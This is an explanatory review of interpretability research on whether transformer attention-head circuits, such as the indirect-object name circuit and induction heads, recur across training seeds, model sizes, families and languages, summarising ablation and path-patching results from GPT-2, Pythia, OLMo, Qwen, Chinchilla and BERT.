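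Each test by He and colleagues used two prompts that mention both John and Mary. The base prompt ends "John gave a drink to", so the answer is "Mary". The donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so the answer is "John". The researchers ran the model on the base prompt and, at the final token, replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those heads' outputs from the donor prompt. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred "John". They looked for the smallest set of heads for which this worked on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

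The study tested GPT-2 small and five models that Stanford researchers had trained with the same number of layers and heads. The five differ from each other only in their random seeds. For each model, the study took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 combinations on 2,048 prompt pairs. It also tried each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, in case a smaller set included heads outside the 14.

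| Model | Accuracy (%) | Best single head (%) | Best pair (%) | Best three (%) | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6 | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | L8H4, L10H10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | L8H0, L10H7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | L8H7, L10H5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | L8H6, L10H0 |
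| Seed 777 | 99.8 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | L8H7, L9H0 |

GPT-2 small's three heads are all S-inhibition heads. The set is much smaller than the 26-head circuit partly because the researchers changed outputs only at the final token, which leaves out heads that work earlier in the sentence. The name movers also work at the final token, but they come after the S-inhibition heads, so they can switch to the other name without being changed directly. Changing the three heads' outputs is enough to switch the answer, but the model may not be able to do the task with those three heads alone.

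In each of the five seed models, the only pair that works has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. This is good evidence that heads that strongly influence the answer develop at a similar depth. L8H6 appears in the sets for both GPT-2 small and seed 343, but only by coincidence. He and colleagues did not assign roles to the seed models' heads, so it is unknown whether the layer 8 heads are S-inhibition heads too.

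All five Stanford models have two of these heads, and GPT-2 small has three. That difference is not evidence about the effect of the seed, because the training data and the attention calculation also differ. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on its own collection of web pages, while Stanford used OpenWebText. The Stanford models also divide each layer's attention scores by the layer's number, from 1 in the first layer to 12 in the last.

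The count also depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small's three heads succeed on 90.5% of the 2,048 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a different sample of prompts could put them below 90%. At a threshold of 95%, the smallest set has four heads in GPT-2 small, three heads in two of the seed models and two heads in the other three models.

Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads, give a clearer picture of what the seed can change. The runs share a design and a training set, and differ in their starting weights and data order. He and colleagues tested each on 1,000 prompt pairs:

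| Heads in smallest set found | Runs | Accuracy (%) | Success of best single head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97.9–99.1 | 97.8–99.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.0–98.9 | 61.4–88.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 90.6–98.6 | 23.6–75.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 97.0 | 28.9 |

In one run, exchanging a single head's output switches the answer almost every time. In another run of about equal accuracy, exchanging the best single head's output does so less than a quarter of the time. The run that needs five heads is the original Pythia-160m, so a researcher who studied only that model would see the least concentrated mechanism of the ten runs. The figure of five is less certain than the others because the team ruled out every pair of heads in that run but may have missed a set of three or four that would suffice.

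The number of heads needed also depends on the task. Choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject took two to four heads in each run, as did choosing "she" or "he" after a name. For repeating a pair of random words, the search found no sufficient set smaller than twelve heads in any run.

The number of heads also changes during training. In the original run, accuracy on the indirect-object task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set found grew from one head to five, with many changes in between.

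He and colleagues also compared successive saved versions of the model whose accuracy differed by less than two points, across all ten runs and four tasks. The smallest number of heads needed to switch the answer changed in 66 of 161 comparisons, but the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. The most influential head was therefore fairly stable within a run.

### False claims from small samples of prompts

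Some of the apparent variation between circuits may come from testing them on too few prompts. Suppose a set of heads succeeds on 89.5% of all possible prompts, just short of a 90% threshold. In a random sample of 100 prompts, it will succeed on 91 or more about 39% of the time. Searching through many sets and reporting the best one makes this kind of error more likely.

He and colleagues measured this risk in the six GPT-2 models. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set, then tested all candidate sets on the same sample of prompts. At least one set appeared to pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. In the Pythia runs, they checked 855 false claims that one fewer head would be enough. The success rates from their own search, which used 256 prompt pairs, would have supported 151 of these claims.

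The procedure keeps drawing new prompt pairs and accepts a claim only when the accumulated evidence passes a fixed threshold, which limits the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. In 3,600 simulated tests of false claims about the GPT-2 models, it accepted none.

Confirming that a set of heads is enough takes few tests when its success rate is far from the threshold and very many when it is close, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests. For seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, confirming that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions. For GPT-2 small, whose best three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, confirming that three are enough took 93,916.

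### Where induction heads form

None of these results shows what determines which head takes on a role. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly for induction heads in a 127-million-parameter model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The model's design follows Llama rather than GPT-2, so it encodes position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

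Researchers separated the model's body (its attention heads and feed-forward networks) from the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. They then trained three models on 100 million words of English, starting each from the same random body but with its own token vectors, data order and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

Head numbers are directly comparable in this experiment because each numbered head starts with the same weights in all three runs. If the starting weights of the body decided which heads became induction heads, the same heads should become induction heads in every run.

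The researchers repeated the experiment with bodies they had already trained, one on English text, another on English sentences with every word replaced by its part of speech, and a third on an artificial language of brackets. In each case they discarded the old token vectors before training the three new models.

The test used repeated random tokens. A head counted as an induction head if it gave more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and as a previous-token head if it gave more than 0.5 to the previous token. The overlap between two runs was the number of heads of a given type found in both, divided by the number found in either. If one run has induction heads at L5H1 and L6H9 and another has them at L6H9 and L7H2, the overlap is 1 / 3 = 0.33.

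| Starting body | Positions with an induction head in any run | In all three runs | Average overlap, induction heads | Average overlap, previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Trained on brackets | 19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Trained on parts of speech | 5 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Trained on English | 4 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The runs that started from the random body formed four induction heads each on average, with none in the same position. A head's initial random weights therefore don't determine on their own whether it becomes an induction head. Something that differed between the runs must also matter, but Fittschen and colleagues changed the token vectors, data order and tokeniser together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

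The lack of overlap is what chance would usually produce. If each run placed four induction heads at random among 144 positions, there would be no overlap between any of the three runs about 71% of the time. But a weak preference for certain heads could easily go undetected in so few runs.

The bodies trained on English or parts of speech already contained induction heads, and these were exactly the heads that all three later runs shared. The body trained on brackets had none, and its three later runs formed induction heads in 19 different positions. Stable heads are unsurprising when a body trained on English is trained on English again, but the parts-of-speech body had not been trained on any English words. Further training seems to keep an existing induction circuit in place, even with entirely new token vectors.

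Fittschen's team also copied just the circuit (the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads) from the English-trained body into a random one. After 30 million words of further training, the model had 79% of the advantage that the complete trained body would have given it. Copying the first layer with six random heads gave 37%. A circuit that the team wrote by hand, without copying any trained weights, worked as well as the complete trained body, and induction heads later formed in the positions the team had chosen.

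These experiments used one small model and short training runs. They show only that an early circuit determines where induction heads later form, and the same may not be true of heads with less clear-cut roles.

### When previous-token heads form

A type of head can appear at a similar point in training across runs even if its position in the model varies. Trott tested this on Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. For 16 saved versions of each model, Trott measured every head's average attention to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories, and used the highest average of any head as the model's score.

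In all 36 models, this measure rose at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all of them accounted for 95% of the variation. The curves for two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99.

The heads' positions varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Later layers generally attended less to the previous token, so the depth of these heads is partly predictable.

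The runs agree on timing, but only roughly. No versions were saved between steps 512 and 1,000, so two runs could differ by hundreds of steps without it showing. Curves that all start low, rise once and then level off will also correlate strongly even if they rise at slightly different times. And because the measure is the maximum over all heads, it could stay high even if the highest-scoring head changed.

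Trott's test examined only attention. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, linked a similar pattern to a model's performance. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the first word shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 came to attend from the noun to that word as the model got better at separating the two meanings. Ablating the heads they had identified made the model worse at this task. The heads were sensitive to the word's position, so they may be previous-token heads that happen to be useful here. The researchers also repeated the timing analysis on all of Pythia-14M's seeds.

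### Same role, different place

A made-up case shows how these findings fit together. Suppose run X has one strong induction head, L5H1, and run Y has one at L6H9. Both heads appear at step 1,000, and both have the same attention pattern. Each experiment would describe the pair differently:

| Experiment | What it compares | Result for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trott | When such a head appears | Same |
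| Fittschen and colleagues | Which numbered head has the role | Different |
| Bali and colleagues | Attention patterns within the same layer | Different, but the same if matches can come from any layer |
| He and colleagues | How many heads can switch an answer | Impossible to tell from these two heads alone |

Trott proposed five axes of correspondence and measured one of them, development. Fittschen et al. measured absolute position. The stability score of Bali et al. combines position with one part of function, where a head attends. He et al. measured function through the heads' effect on the output, but for a set of heads rather than for each head separately.

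Previous-token and induction heads are therefore likely to appear again in a new run of a similar model, at roughly predictable depths but with unpredictable numbers. The previous-token heads, at least, also appear at a fairly predictable time. How much a task depends on any one head is harder to predict, because this varied widely between Pythia runs with the same design and data.

None of the four experiments traced the complete indirect-object circuit in a retrained GPT-2, so it is still unclear whether negative or backup name movers would appear in another run or are specific to the weights OpenAI released. The Stanford models are public, so researchers could repeat the path patching on them without training anything.

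### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues asked the same question about neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. They used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium from the same Stanford project. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and matched every neuron in one model with the neuron in each other model whose activation correlated with it most strongly.

They then subtracted a baseline. To calculate it, they randomly mixed the neurons in each layer of the other model and found each neuron's highest correlation with any of these mixtures. A neuron whose highest correlation is 0.75 with another neuron and 0.20 with a mixture has an excess correlation of 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5.

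Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160m met this standard. The team acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary, but most neurons clearly have no close counterpart in another run. Those that do can usually be described simply. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

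A fair comparison of how repeatable heads and neurons are would need the same kind of baseline for both. The neuron study subtracted a baseline, which lowered its scores, but Bali and colleagues did not. So although even the least stable layer in the 8-layer model averaged 0.70, this doesn't show that heads are much more repeatable than neurons.

Some of the universal neurons also provide indirect evidence about heads. Gurnee and colleagues found more than 20 in GPT-2 medium that respond to the previous token, such as one that is active when the previous token contains a comma. A neuron can do this only if an attention head has brought that information to the current position. These neurons recur across the five seeds, so each of those models must have heads that carry information from one token to the next.

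## Whether the same heads appear in other sizes and families of model

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so findings about its heads are more useful if they also hold in larger models and in models from other developers. They could carry over in three ways, each of which needs its own test. Another model may contain the same kind of head, such as one that copies names. It may also connect that head to the same kinds of heads, such as something like an S-inhibition head that steers where it attends. And it may depend on the head as much as GPT-2 small does. Researchers have found familiar kinds of heads in most of the models they have examined, but the connections between heads vary, and how much the models depend on the heads varies even more.

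### The name circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They found the same chain of heads. At the end of the chain, three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 steer mover heads in layer 14 and later.

They then looked for the circuit behind a second task, Colored Objects. Each prompt starts with a solved example, then lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

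Of the 32 heads in either task's circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The inhibition heads and a negative mover head mattered only in the name task. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads directed the mover heads instead, by carrying information about the question to the final token. But a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit.

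The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the unhelpful heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Negative mover head | 78.1 |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5 |
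| All four | 93.7 |

The researchers specified which colours were wrong when they intervened on these heads, so the model did not improve at the task by itself. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so the gain from intervening on it was predictable. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because, after the intervention on all four heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, although their attention had not been changed directly. This is expected from the name circuit, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads seems to work on quite different text too.

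The overlap between the two tasks was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects were the same on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL none were, but five of the top ten heads on the name task played the same role, as movers or negative movers, on the colour task. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so it can have many of one kind, and different ones may matter most on different tasks. Merullo measured only direct effects on the output in these two models, so the results don't show how the heads are connected.

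### Stable steps, changing heads in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved version they tested, they identified heads by function and used path patching to measure how much of each step those heads accounted for:

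share = effect of the identified heads ÷ effect of all heads that could influence the step

If patching every head that feeds the name movers changes the logit difference by 2.0, and patching only the S-inhibition heads changes it by 1.4, the S-inhibition heads' share is 1.4 / 2.0 = 70%. The measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed.

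Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost that role near the end of training, just as L11H0 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

These results support the claim that the same kinds of heads carry out the same steps across model sizes, with some exceptions. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, has no duplicate-token heads. Other mechanisms may also contribute, because unclassified heads can account for up to half of a step. All the Pythia models share a design and training data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the findings hold in other families.

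### Models trained on other languages

*The Same But Different* compares GPT-2 small with a model of the same design and size trained on Chinese. The Chinese model is a distilled version of CPM, meaning it was trained to imitate that larger model. The researchers translated the name task into Chinese, and the Chinese model preferred the right name 84.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 on the English version. Using path patching, they found nearly the same circuit in both models, from duplicate-token heads to name movers.

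They also tested BLOOM-560M, a single model trained on many languages. They counted how often each head made a large contribution on each task. These counts correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the name task, but only 0.48 between the English name task and an English task about verb tenses. Which heads made large contributions in BLOOM therefore depended more on the task than on the language.

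Some heads specialise by language. In Qwen2-0.5B, one head that copies verbs was active in both English and Chinese, while another that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. Chinese verbs don't change form for the past tense, so such a head would be of little use in Chinese.

The circuit a model uses can depend more on a prompt's sentence template than on its language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped name prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese by how similar their circuits were. The prompts separated first by template, then by language.

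### The same kind of head with the opposite effect

Finding heads that suppress a name in two models doesn't show that they affect the answer in the same way. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, the negative mover head attends to the second "John" instead and lowers the score of the wrong answer. It has the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads in Pythia also help by lowering the wrong name's score, and the Chinese model has a head that does the same.

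McDougall and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 small's negative name movers are copy suppression heads, but *The Same But Different* treats the Chinese model's copy suppression head as a different type. The difference may come from the input each head receives. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have already promoted "Mary". Tigges's team suggest that in Pythia both names are already strong predictions, and the head suppresses the one that occurs more often.

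The connections between heads also differ, as the Chinese model's suppression head reads directly from the duplicate-token heads, without S-inhibition heads in between. Researchers therefore cannot assume that removing a copy suppression head from a new model would improve its answers just because it does so for GPT-2 small on this task.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a far larger model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They studied how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that 32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter. Inserting the outputs that these 45 components produced on another question recovered most of the model's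 performance on that other question.

Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the final token to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. They are steered by "content gatherer" heads, a term Merullo's team borrowed for GPT-2 medium, which carry information from the text of the answer to the final token. This resembles the way S-inhibition heads steer name movers, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2's own heads recur. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a model as small as GPT-2 probably has no such circuit to compare.

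The heads were easier to find than to explain. When the options were labelled A to D, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of the "correct letter" heads to three dimensions without losing performance. When the labels were random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both an option's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

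### Billion-parameter models with random controls

None of these studies tested whether models from different developers depend on the same kinds of heads to the same extent. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) partly addressed this question with three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

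The procedure screens every head for a chosen attention pattern, removes the heads that pass, and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. To find induction heads, Xu used sequences of 256 random tokens in which one pair of tokens was due to repeat at the end. A head passed if the token it should attend to received at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline for other tokens.

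| Model | Induction heads found | Accuracy before removal (%) | After removing them (%) | After removing random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

All three models have heads with the induction pattern, but the evidence that the models depend on these heads is weaker than it looks, because accuracy was very low even before any were removed. Removing them from OLMo reduced the number of correct answers from 20 to one, out of 2,000 test sequences. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy. In Pythia 1B, with a looser threshold, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% depending on which of nine random sets of heads was removed. Removing random heads can therefore raise accuracy ninefold, which makes the starting accuracy a poor measure of how well the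 model can copy. A test on ordinary web text is more convincing. Where the next word had already occurred, removing OLMoE's four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads also reduced accuracy to 0.30% or less in every model, which fits the usual connection between previous-token and induction heads. However, the random-control figures are identical to those in the induction-head experiment, even though the induction heads are mostly in other layers, so this experiment may not have had a separate control.

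In a companion study, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the procedure to the name task. The three models gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one in more than 99% of sentences, but removing the same kinds of heads affected them very differently. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for ten random sets in brackets where the study lists one:

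| Model | Accuracy (%) | Previous-token heads removed | Name movers removed | S-inhibition heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4 | −82 | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8 | +6 | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6 | +26 | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

Xu concludes that each model relies mainly on a different kind of head. The differences are large, but the accuracy measure exaggerates some of them. An answer counts as correct only if the right name outscores every other token, including words such as "the". Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE therefore depends on these heads by the measure that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small.

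Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for removed heads, can also hide how much the model depends on its name movers. Because of this, even GPT-2 small seems to depend little on them, although Xu describes them as the primary cause in that model. Pythia 1B may compensate in a similar way. Removing its name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

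The screen also selects heads only by where they attend, so it can pick heads that hinder a task. In one test, Pythia 1B had to recall which city each of two people lived in. Removing five heads that attended to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city.

Xu also reports that "GPT-2 124M" fails the name task, ranking the right name above the wrong one in only 57% of sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2 small succeeds more than 99% of the time, so Xu's model is probably the one in the companion study, which has GPT-2's design but was trained on a different collection of web text. If so, the design alone doesn't guarantee that the name circuit will form.

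### When heads share keys and values

Comparisons with newer models face a further problem, which is deciding what counts as one head. In GPT-2, BERT and Pythia, every head has its own query, key and value weights. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set. If g is the group that head n belongs to, the head computes

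Aⁿᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qⁿᵢ · kᵍⱼ / √d)

hⁿᵢ = W_Oⁿ Σⱼ Aⁿᵢⱼ vᵍⱼ

Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern, and it writes its output through its own part of W_O. But the heads in a group share what they read from each token, so changing it for one head changes it for all of them.

Suppose two heads share values of 2 for "Mary" and 3 for "John". The first gives "Mary" 90% of its attention and "John" 10%, so it outputs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. The second reverses these percentages and outputs 2.9. Setting the first head's output to zero removes only the 2.1, while setting the shared values to zero removes both outputs.

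The choice between these two ablations affects how concentrated a circuit appears. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many ablations it took to do 80% damage to a task in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, removing shared values in the latter:

| Model | Heads per set of keys and values | Ablations, name task | Ablations, repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | More than 20 |
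| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that grouped-query attention makes large models easier to study. But the ablation counts aren't directly comparable, because six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B can disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 that had to be ablated in Pythia-1.4B. Removing the output of one head at a time in both families would allow a fairer comparison.

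The effect of removing a head also depends on its layer. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most damaging ablation on the name task was in the first layer, where it could disrupt almost everything that follows. Venkatesh's control for this task was a random head in a middle layer, but Xu's experiments show why the control needs to come from the same layer. In OLMo 1B, removing five random heads from the first layer lowered accuracy at continuing series, such as the days of the week, by 57.5 points on average. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

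Whether researchers find induction heads in a model can depend on the test they use. Venkatesh reports no functional induction heads in Pythia-160M, but the model's loss on that test was 7.7 nats worse than guessing, which suggests that the test was a poor fit for the model. Xu found two heads in the same model whose removal cut copying accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%.

### GPT-2 and BERT compared

There seems to be no published study that directly matches the heads of GPT-2 small with those of BERT-base. The comparison therefore has to rely on separate studies with different methods:

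| Role | GPT-2 small | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | L4H11 | Several heads |
| Attend by default to a token with little content | Many heads, to the first token | Many heads, to [SEP] |
| Attend to another copy of the same word | L0H1, L3H0 | Heads in layers 2 and 4 |
| Attend to the next token | Impossible | Several heads |
| Link "the" to a later noun | Impossible | 8-11 |
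| Link a direct object to an earlier verb | Possible, but no test of single heads found | 8-10 |
| Link phrases that refer to the same thing | No comparable test found | 5-4 |
| Continue a repeated sequence (induction) | L5H1, L5H5 and others | No test found |
| Move or suppress names | L9H9, L10H7 and others | No test found |
| Give the next item in a series | One head | No test found |

The three roles documented in both models depend on a token's position or identity, and none requires grammar. The heads match mainly in where they attend. GPT-2's default token depends on its position, while BERT's depends on its identity. Merullo and colleagues tentatively link the two. On the colour task, GPT-2 medium's negative mover head attends mostly to the first token, which they interpret as the head being "parked", and they cite Kobayashi's findings on BERT as a related result.

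The heads that attend to later words depend on BERT's two-directional attention. The effect of the training task is less clear. Induction is directly useful for predicting the next word, but BERT could also use something like it to fill in a masked word. In "red fox ran red [mask]", a GPT-2 induction head at the second "red" matches it with the earlier "red". At BERT's masked position, the current token is the mask, so matching it with an earlier copy would be useless. A head there would have to match the word before the mask with the word before "fox". Both its query and its keys would need information about the previous token, whereas GPT-2's two-step mechanism needs this only in the keys. BERT could also match the words that follow the mask.

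Researchers could test this by giving BERT a sequence of random tokens and a copy with one token masked, then ablating the heads that attend from the mask to the matching token in the original. The name task would work too, with a mask in place of the final name. If BERT lacked such heads, the cause could be its training task, its two-directional attention or its training text. To help separate these explanations, researchers could train a model with one-directional attention to recover masked words, using the same training text as a GPT-2 model.
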